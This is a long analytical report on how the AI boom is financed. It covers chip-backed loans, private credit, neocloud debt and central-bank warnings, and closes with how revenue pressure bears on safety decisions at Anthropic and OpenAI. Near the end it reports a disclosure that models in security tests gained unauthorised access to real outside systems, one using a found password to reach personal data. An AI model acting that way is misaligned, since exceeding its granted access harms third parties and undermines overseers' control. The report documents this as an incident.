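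Some chipmakers reduce this risk by guaranteeing a minimum value for the chips. The Fed found that makers of graphics chips often do this to help AI companies buy their products, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). If the chipmaker in the example had guaranteed a value of $50 million at the end of the second year, the lender would lose only $2.5 million. The chipmaker would pay the remaining $7.7 million, or $28.9 million if prices had halved. A fall in demand would then reduce its sales while it was paying out on its guarantees. The Fed concluded that such companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

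The length of a loan matters as much as the chips that secure it. Jeffrey Gundlach, a prominent bond investor, compared long-term bonds secured on graphics chips to a 30-year security backed by bananas. Most chip loans are much shorter, but a neocloud that plans to repay one loan with another faces a similar problem, because its chips will be worth less when it applies for the second.

### Private credit and insurers

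Private credit means loans from investment funds and other institutions instead of banks or public bond markets. The money usually comes from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. 许 describes a $35 billion private loan, secured on chips for Anthropic, that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed in June 2026. Broadcom makes the chips for Google and backs the entity that borrows the money. Anthropic uses the money to buy the chips, and Google owns part of Anthropic.

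Morgan Stanley arranged the deal and also lent money to investors in it. Such loans make losses larger for the investor. Suppose a fund buys $100 of the debt with $20 of its own money and $80 from a bank. If the debt loses 10% of its value, the fund loses half its money and the bank loses nothing. If the debt loses 30%, the fund loses all $20 and the bank loses $10.

Life insurers are important lenders because they collect money today for payments they will make over decades. Apollo's insurance company, Athene, sells annuities, which pay retired people a regular income, and invests some of the proceeds in vehicles that finance AI infrastructure. If the investments fail, Athene still owes the retirees the same income, so Apollo's shareholders take the first losses. The retirees would be at risk only if the losses used up Athene's capital, and US state guarantee funds cover annuities up to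 a limit.

According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of the debt that finances data centres. One group of these funds, business development companies, was already limiting withdrawals this autumn because investors were taking out more money than they were putting in. The limits mean the funds don't have to sell loans at low prices, but investors can't get their money out when they want it.

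Banks are less directly involved, but the biggest American ones have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre builders, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. Much of this is lending to very safe borrowers. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024.

### How a shortfall would spread

If the 1% of businesses that spend the most on AI cut that spending by 30%, developers would lose about a quarter of their business revenue. Usage can fall within weeks, but most of the losses further along the chain would take much longer to appear.

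An AI developer short of revenue would first stop renting computing power on short-term deals, which would lower the prices that every company with spare chips could charge. It would then cancel the contracts that allow it and ask suppliers to accept smaller or later payments on the rest. Anthropic has enough cash to delay this for years. OpenAI would have to start negotiating much sooner if investors refused to provide more money.

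The suppliers might well agree, since a cloud provider that forced its largest customer into bankruptcy would have to find a new customer in a weak market. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in the developers, which gives them another reason to accept delays. Their profits would fall, but they could still pay their debts.

Neoclouds and single-tenant data centres would suffer more. According to Roytburg, Morgan Stanley warned in the summer that up to $300 billion of bonds funding the neoclouds' expansion could be vulnerable if token prices did not keep up. Roytburg describes the borrowers as companies that built data centres before signing tenants. Businesses on Ramp were paying 68 cents per million tokens when Roytburg's article appeared in September, and the price has fallen further since. At 9%, interest on $300 billion of bonds would be $27 billion a year, about 40% of what Gartner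 expects businesses to spend on renting AI infrastructure in 2027. But Gartner's figure probably omits some of the neoclouds' contracts with AI developers.

A neocloud without enough income would stop paying its lenders, who would take its chips and sell them. The sales would lower the price of similar chips, so the chips securing other loans would be worth less. Lenders would then demand more collateral or refuse to renew loans, and even a neocloud whose customers were still paying could fail. A failed neocloud's shareholders would lose everything, and its unsecured bondholders would bear the next losses. Lenders with a claim on the chips would recover the most.

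Lenders could stop lending before any customer cuts spending, because they try to anticipate losses. Elon Musk said in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access" for companies that depend wholly on AI data centres, and that more than 200 neoclouds might fail or merge. Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers and had just borrowed $40 billion. But the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt suggests that lenders were worried too, and Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating by 2030.

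If revenue falls short, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would absorb much of the loss. They can pay for computing they don't need out of their other profits, at their shareholders' expense, so landlords and lenders that rely on them should still be paid. The four companies would also order fewer chips and buildings, so Nvidia, Broadcom and construction firms would lose sales. Oracle is the most vulnerable of the big companies, because it would still owe its landlords and bondholders if OpenAI paid it less.

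Shareholders would probably lose far more than lenders. If half of the $300 billion of neocloud bonds defaulted and lenders recovered 40% of that half, they would lose $90 billion. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though they later regained part of it. A fall of that size can reduce spending by households that own shares, and force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell other assets.

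### What central banks and international institutions have found

The Fed examined the financing of data centres in detail for the first time in its November 2026 stability report. In a speech about the report, Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said he expected the seven technology companies it covers to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year, in addition to their future commitments. Barr also warned that panics could be worse because investors cannot tell who holds the risk. In the Fed's autumn survey, 87% of 23 contacts at banks, funds and other financial firms named AI as a notable risk, up from 50% in May.

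The Fed's report also contains reassuring evidence. Banks' capital is near historical highs, company debt has been falling relative to the size of the economy, and household debt is low by past standards. Wang and Chen point out that the AI boom has not involved the heavy household borrowing that made housing bubbles damaging.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank is especially concerned that several problems could occur at once. Government debts are high, the conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices, and hedge funds have borrowed heavily to buy government bonds. If those funds lost money on AI shares, they might have to sell the bonds, which would raise borrowing costs even for governments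 with no connection to AI.

The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital may be contributing to higher interest rates around the world, and Torsten Slok of Apollo has described a "shortage of capital" as AI companies compete with governments for the same savings. A family taking out a mortgage could therefore pay slightly more because of data-centre construction, even if every AI loan is repaid. Still, the Bank found that Britain's banks and financial system had been resilient through the autumn's market swings.

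In its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook* update, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points from a forecast of 3.3%. Shares are now worth much more relative to the economy than when the dot-com bubble burst, so a smaller percentage fall could affect consumers as much as the fall did then. The IMF made this estimate before most of this year's borrowing.

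*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin published the same month, reported that private credit to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The interest rates were close to those on loans to other companies, even though shareholders were expecting extraordinary growth from AI. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much. The $200 billion total is already out of date, since it predates the $35 billion loan for Anthropic's chips, made five months later.

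### The telecoms boom of the 1990s

The closest precedent is the rush to build fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. The Fed's report says the pace of today's data-centre investment may soon exceed that of the telecoms boom. Then, as now, companies borrowed to meet demand they expected to grow for years. Executives at WorldCom, a large American telecoms company, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague found it was doubling about once a year.

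By 2000, Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion of financing. It had agreed to lend as much as $2 billion to one of them, WinStar, a young company that provided wireless connections to offices. WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent, and its past sales to WinStar turned out to have depended on its own loans.

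Today's chipmakers are in a similar position when they invest in their customers or guarantee the value of chips. But a shareholder cannot demand repayment, so an investment by Nvidia doesn't push a customer towards bankruptcy as a loan from Lucent could. Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent was, and its losses would fall on shareholders who have already earned a great deal from the boom.

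Falling prices caused much of the damage in the telecoms crash. Better equipment let each fibre carry many times more data, and so many companies had laid cables that most of the fibre was still unused years later. Traffic kept growing throughout the crash, but revenue per unit of traffic collapsed. Software that produces more tokens on the same chip could similarly hurt data-centre owners if token purchases don't grow fast enough.

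WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history in July 2002. Its bondholders eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million and could run the network without most of the old debts. Such cheap capacity later helped make online video and cloud computing affordable.

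Today's investment differs from the telecoms boom in two important ways. The leading companies have large profits from other businesses, which most of the telecoms builders lacked, and their data centres are full, whereas most of the fibre had never carried a signal. Borrowing by neoclouds resembles borrowing in the telecoms boom much more closely than Microsoft's does.

### Railways, and what remained after the crashes

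Investment in AI computing is about 2% of America's yearly output, while British railway companies spent roughly 7% of national income at their peak in 1847. The railway companies raised most of that money by selling shares rather than borrowing. Investors typically paid about a tenth of a share's price up front and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. When the companies called in the money in 1846 and 1847, many shareholders had to sell other investments to pay. Railway share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850.

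Today's computing commitments carry the same kind of risk, because companies have promised payments based on the income they expect, and the payments come due whether or not that income has arrived. The British investors could renegotiate only by giving up their shares, whereas an AI developer can bargain with a few suppliers that also want it to survive.

American railways relied more on bonds, and their failures hurt lenders and banks. In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and a financial panic followed. After another panic in 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of America's railway mileage went into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run the failed business. Many bondholders had to accept lower interest or exchange their bonds for shares. Most trains kept running because a working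 railway was worth more than its scrap.

In Britain, the railway network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 by 1850, although companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. Passengers and manufacturers benefited from the railways, but many of the people who paid for them were ruined. Wang and Chen cite the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that new technologies often go through a period of financial excess before they are used well across the economy. They also warn against relying on comparisons with earlier technologies, because AI has a different supply chain and makes money in different ways.

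The biggest difference for lenders is how long the assets last. A railway embankment or a buried cable can serve its next owner for decades, but a chip bought in 2026 may earn little by 2032. Most of the investment goes on equipment that loses its value this quickly, so a new owner would get much less than the buyers of bankrupt railways did.

The buildings, land and power connections would still be useful after a crash. Feeley expects lenders to recover most of their money from sites that already have electricity, with large, creditworthy companies buying them at a discount. New grid connections can take years, so such a site could be valuable even when its chips are not. Meta, Microsoft or Google might then own more data centres than before, bought for less than the original lenders paid to build them.

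## What does this pattern of spending reward?

Revenue from heavy AI users, and debt raised in expectation of more revenue, affect what each company does next. Contracts, accounts and payment records document many of these choices but seldom the reasons for them, so most claims about motives are inferences from who pays whom.

### Coding, long tasks and frequent releases

Anthropic charged by usage for about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue, or 83%, according to a Chinese summary of its prospectus by Starc (2026), *Anthropic 首次公开招股书*. With this pricing, an AI developer earns most from work that uses many tokens, such as long tasks done by coding agents. Anthropic also has no plan to sell advertising, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, so it can't use ad revenue to make up for light use.

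The developers' products fit this incentive. Claude Code and Codex are both built around long tasks, and their sales grew from about $1 billion a year to $24 billion. But revenue may not have determined the direction of the developers' research, because a company that constantly writes software would want a good coding model even without customers.

Usage pricing also gives a developer little reason to remove the repetition in agents' work. Competition limits the problem, since a rival could adopt a more efficient method first and advertise lower bills.

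This spending rewards new models as much as coding. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and Azhar concludes that new models seem to trigger growth. Anthropic has released at least five since November 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4.5.

The 80% figure overstates the revenue a developer would lose by releasing a model late. When a developer brings out a better model at a similar price, most customers switch to it, and their old spending then counts as revenue from the new model. A delay would therefore lose only the revenue from customers who left for a competitor and from the extra work the new model would have made possible. A US export order in June made Anthropic's best model unavailable for 19 days, and the company's revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter. A six-month delay while OpenAI kept releasing models would probably do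 much more harm.

### Contracts that make leaving expensive

PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, estimated in June that half of a developer's lead on benchmarks disappears within six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. A developer therefore has good reason to sign customers to contracts while it is ahead.

Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they promise to spend a minimum amount. Suppose a company's AI work would cost $10 million a year at list prices, and Anthropic's 20% discount brings the bill to $8 million. A competitor then offers to do 30% of the work at 40% below Anthropic's list price.

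| | Discount with no minimum | Discount with an $8m minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaves all its work with Anthropic | $8.0m | $8.0m |
| Company moves 30% of it to the competitor | $7.4m | $9.8m |

Without the minimum, the company would save $600,000 by moving the work. Because it owes Anthropic the full $8 million either way, the move instead costs an extra $1.8 million. The competitor would have to do the work for free to match the cost of staying with Anthropic.

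The contracts are documented, but the wish to shut out competitors is an inference. It is equally plausible that Anthropic wants the contracts because it owes its own suppliers minimum payments for years ahead. Guaranteed income would also reduce the money it loses by postponing a release, so they could improve safety even if they harm competition.

### Wages and automated research

AI spending already equals nearly 30% of the estimated market for subscription software, so developers will eventually need money from other budgets. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus points to the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers produce each year. To keep computing costs at 55% of its revenue, Anthropic needs $129 billion of revenue over the next year, which is only about 0.3% of that $40 trillion.

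Lorica points out that the value of the work is not the same as AI developers' potential revenue. Still, the figure shows investors where Anthropic hopes to grow. AI developers gain more from agents that finish whole jobs than from assistants that help with them, but the public evidence doesn't show whether developers prefer customers to cut staff or to produce more with the same staff.

AI research is one of the jobs developers most want to automate. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical account by Tech Trenches, two Anthropic authors wrote in June that the company's model produced more than 80% of the code the company shipped. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying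 that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which speed up the work further.

Coding revenue supports this plan by helping to pay for the computing, about 73% of which went on research and internal use in the first half of 2026. It also rewards the skills that research needs, because an agent that can work on a customer's software for hours can do much of the same work on Anthropic's. The money and the research are both documented. It is reasonable to infer that customers' spending has sped up the automation of research, but investors would probably have paid for some of it anyway.

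### Why suppliers keep building and buyers economise

Cloud and chip companies that fund their customers protect their own sales. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic and own shares in it, have reasons to keep it solvent even when it takes sales from their own models.

Cloud providers also risk more, at least in the short run, by building too little than by building too much. A provider without spare capacity loses a customer this year, while depreciation spreads the loss on an empty data centre over many years. An executive who expects competitors to build may reasonably decide to build too, even if the industry ends up with too much capacity. The building is documented, but this explanation of the motive is an inference. Executives say they are building because they have more orders than they can fill.

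Buyers have the opposite incentive. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. A 9% saving could still be many times what the AI cost, but it disappointed companies that had expected more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

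Companies have responded with spending limits and cheaper default models. These measures reward developers for making small, reliable models as well as powerful ones. They could also reward less careful suppliers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that competition from less restricted open Chinese models might lead American developers to rethink some of their own restrictions.

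### What governments stand to lose

A government has reason to protect an investment that supports growth, share prices and pensions. In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". The next month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. The order's main justification was competition with other countries, so it is only weak evidence that the administration was protecting investors.

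Sacks also ruled out a federal bailout. OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that the government could guarantee loans for chips, then said the company wasn't asking for one.

The US government twice acted against Anthropic's revenue in 2026. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a security risk. Nolan reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Later, the government's export order took Anthropic's best model off the market. The pressure to protect the industry evidently doesn't always outweigh other political aims. It would probably be strongest after a fall in share prices, when a new safety rule could be blamed for the next fall.

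### What Anthropic's prospectus says about safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to the prospectus, this means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law doesn't set how much weight the directors must give each one.

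The prospectus describes ways Anthropic could lose revenue. Before each release, a team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Anthropic also warns that the dispute with the Pentagon may lead customers to postpone or abandon purchases. It says it could also face "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

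The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a commercial cost to keep a restriction on its models. Its revenue still grew about fourteenfold in the first half of the year, so the dispute doesn't show what the company would give up if a restriction threatened most of its income.

Other passages suggest that this spending rewards speed. Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that those models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). According to Rijo, Anthropic added in a November amendment that it might "imminently meet" its own policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress.

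Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. It will admit outside evaluators, but considers other measures worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. The company likewise said in June that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Buntz (2026) notes in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic made this proposal just after raising $65 billion.

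An example with invented quarterly revenues shows why a developer might set this condition. Two developers each have a new model that would benefit from three more months of testing.

| | B releases now | B delays |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A $20bn, B $20bn | A $24bn, B $14bn |
| **A delays** | A $14bn, B $24bn | A $18bn, B $18bn |

Delaying costs A $6 billion if B goes ahead, but only $2 billion if B delays too. Once B has agreed to wait, A can gain $6 billion by breaking the agreement, so each needs a way to check what the other is doing. A private agreement between competitors to hold back products could also break competition law, which is a reason to ask for legislation instead.

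Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models and that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". In a follow-up essay in November, he proposed principles for new laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing in general.

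Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is and whether China would cooperate. Neither question depends on Anthropic's finances, but Lifland's plan would cost a company with Anthropic's computing contracts much more than Amodei's would.

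### Who could order a delay

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already creates. Competition can therefore be part of the argument for a release.

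The trust has limited power over the board. Ortutay reports that it elects three of the seven directors, and that shareholders elect three more in votes where the founders have a 50.1% majority. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make management's everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

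The founders therefore matter most, because outside shareholders can't outvote them. Those shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model, or easily force it to wait. Sharma found that shareholders need 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year to enforce the trust agreement in court, which only a very large investor could manage.

### How computing bills make delay costly

Sharma suggests boards should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70.7 billion over the first year of its commitments, or $17.4 billion every 90 days. That is slightly more than its third-quarter revenue, and most of it will be due whether or not a new model is on sale.

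The following estimate starts from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, and the cash and short-term investments of about $210 billion it had after its share sale. It assumes that losing sales would not reduce Anthropic's computing costs.

| Revenue lost because of a 90-day delay | Amount | Adjusted result for the quarter | Loss of revenue as a share of cash |
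|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7bn | $0.8bn profit | 0.8% |
| 25% | $4.25bn | $1.75bn loss | 2.0% |
| 50% | $8.5bn | $6.0bn loss | 4.0% |

Anthropic could easily afford any of these delays. Their real cost may be lower while computing is scarce, because capacity the new model doesn't use could replace expensive short-term rentals.

The share price puts more pressure on Anthropic than cash does. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected in October, a lasting 10% fall in revenue would cost shareholders about $150 billion if the company's value fell in proportion. Employees who are partly paid in shares would share the loss. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to avoid a fall but doesn't remove it, because their causes would receive less. If revenue fell far enough for Anthropic to miss some of its obligations, that could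 trigger defaults on others and speed up its debt repayments, according to a company warning reported by Mills.

OpenAI has much less room to delay, because if a delay worried its investors, it could lose both sales and the funding that covers its losses. If any developer is hurrying because of fixed bills, it is more likely to be OpenAI. This is an inference from its finances, not from evidence of what its managers have decided.

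### The dispute at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported the company's claim that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to the way Korbak communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator, and that this contact was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

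David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned that autumn and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

People in charge of safety reports and outside evaluation are well placed to notice if a company is cutting corners, so their complaints deserve weight. But former employees in a dispute have reasons to present themselves well, and so does an employer that is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Any company might dismiss staff for sharing confidential information, whatever its attitude to safety. Seeing the messages to METR and the rules that OpenAI says the researchers broke would help settle which account is right. To connect the dispute with commercial pressure, outsiders would also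 need to know whether managers had shortened a test or rejected a warning to meet a launch date.

### When customers and investors pay for safety

Many business customers want AI that is dependable and easy to check. Banks in particular are holding back because of security and regulation. A developer that solved those problems could win money that cautious companies aren't yet spending. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

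A serious failure could also drive customers away. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to become an administrator and reach someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. A bank would still want to know why its supplier's tests had reached real systems, and could ask for better controls before renewing its contract.

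But customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. Access controls, records of an agent's actions and protection against hijacking are useful to a bank and also make dangerous behaviour easier to detect. A bank gains little by paying to reduce the risk that somebody else will use AI to make a biological weapon, because that harm would fall on everyone. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The customers who provide most of the revenue are also mostly young technology companies, which usually face fewer audit rules than banks.

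Public investors add another kind of pressure. Listed companies must publish regular accounts, and shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements. Gadinis expects Anthropic to reveal much more as a result, because people will ask questions and the company will want investors' trust. For example, in its November amendment, one week after its first public filing, Anthropic told investors that AI might soon speed up its own progress enough to meet the definition in the company's safety policy. Anthropic based this judgement on internal estimates.

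Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everybody else, and calls for a separate prospectus on those. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a company can meet its duties by explaining how a disaster might reduce the value of those shares. A long list of warnings also helps the company defend itself if one comes true. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Disclosure gives outsiders more information to judge the company by, but doesn't oblige it to delay anything.

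### Evidence that would show which pressure is winning

Companies can easily make public statements about safety in a good year. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come if pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. Evidence from such a period would be much more useful than statements made in good years.

| Evidence | Sign that revenue is winning | Sign that safety is winning |
|---|---|---|
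| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | It shrinks when a competitor releases first | It stays the same or grows, even in a weak quarter |
| Outside testing | Evaluators get a few days and can't publish objections | Evaluators get enough time and publish what they find |
| Research budget | Safety research is the first thing cut | Safety research keeps its share of staff and computing |
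| Disagreements over a release | Managers go ahead and explain later | The board or trust stops a release, and managers comply |

None of these measures is reliable alone. Better automated tests could shorten the testing period without making it less thorough, and a company short of chips might describe an unavoidable delay as caution. Developers can call almost any research "safety", and the published totals for Anthropic's research computing don't separate safety from work on new models. Withholding a finished model that customers want to buy is stronger evidence, because the company gives up identifiable sales. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has announced one model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, although an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day.

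Anthropic may soon provide a better test. If AI speeds up Anthropic's research as much as the company expects, its policy will require extra safety measures. Outsiders could then compare the date it completes them with the date of its next major release.
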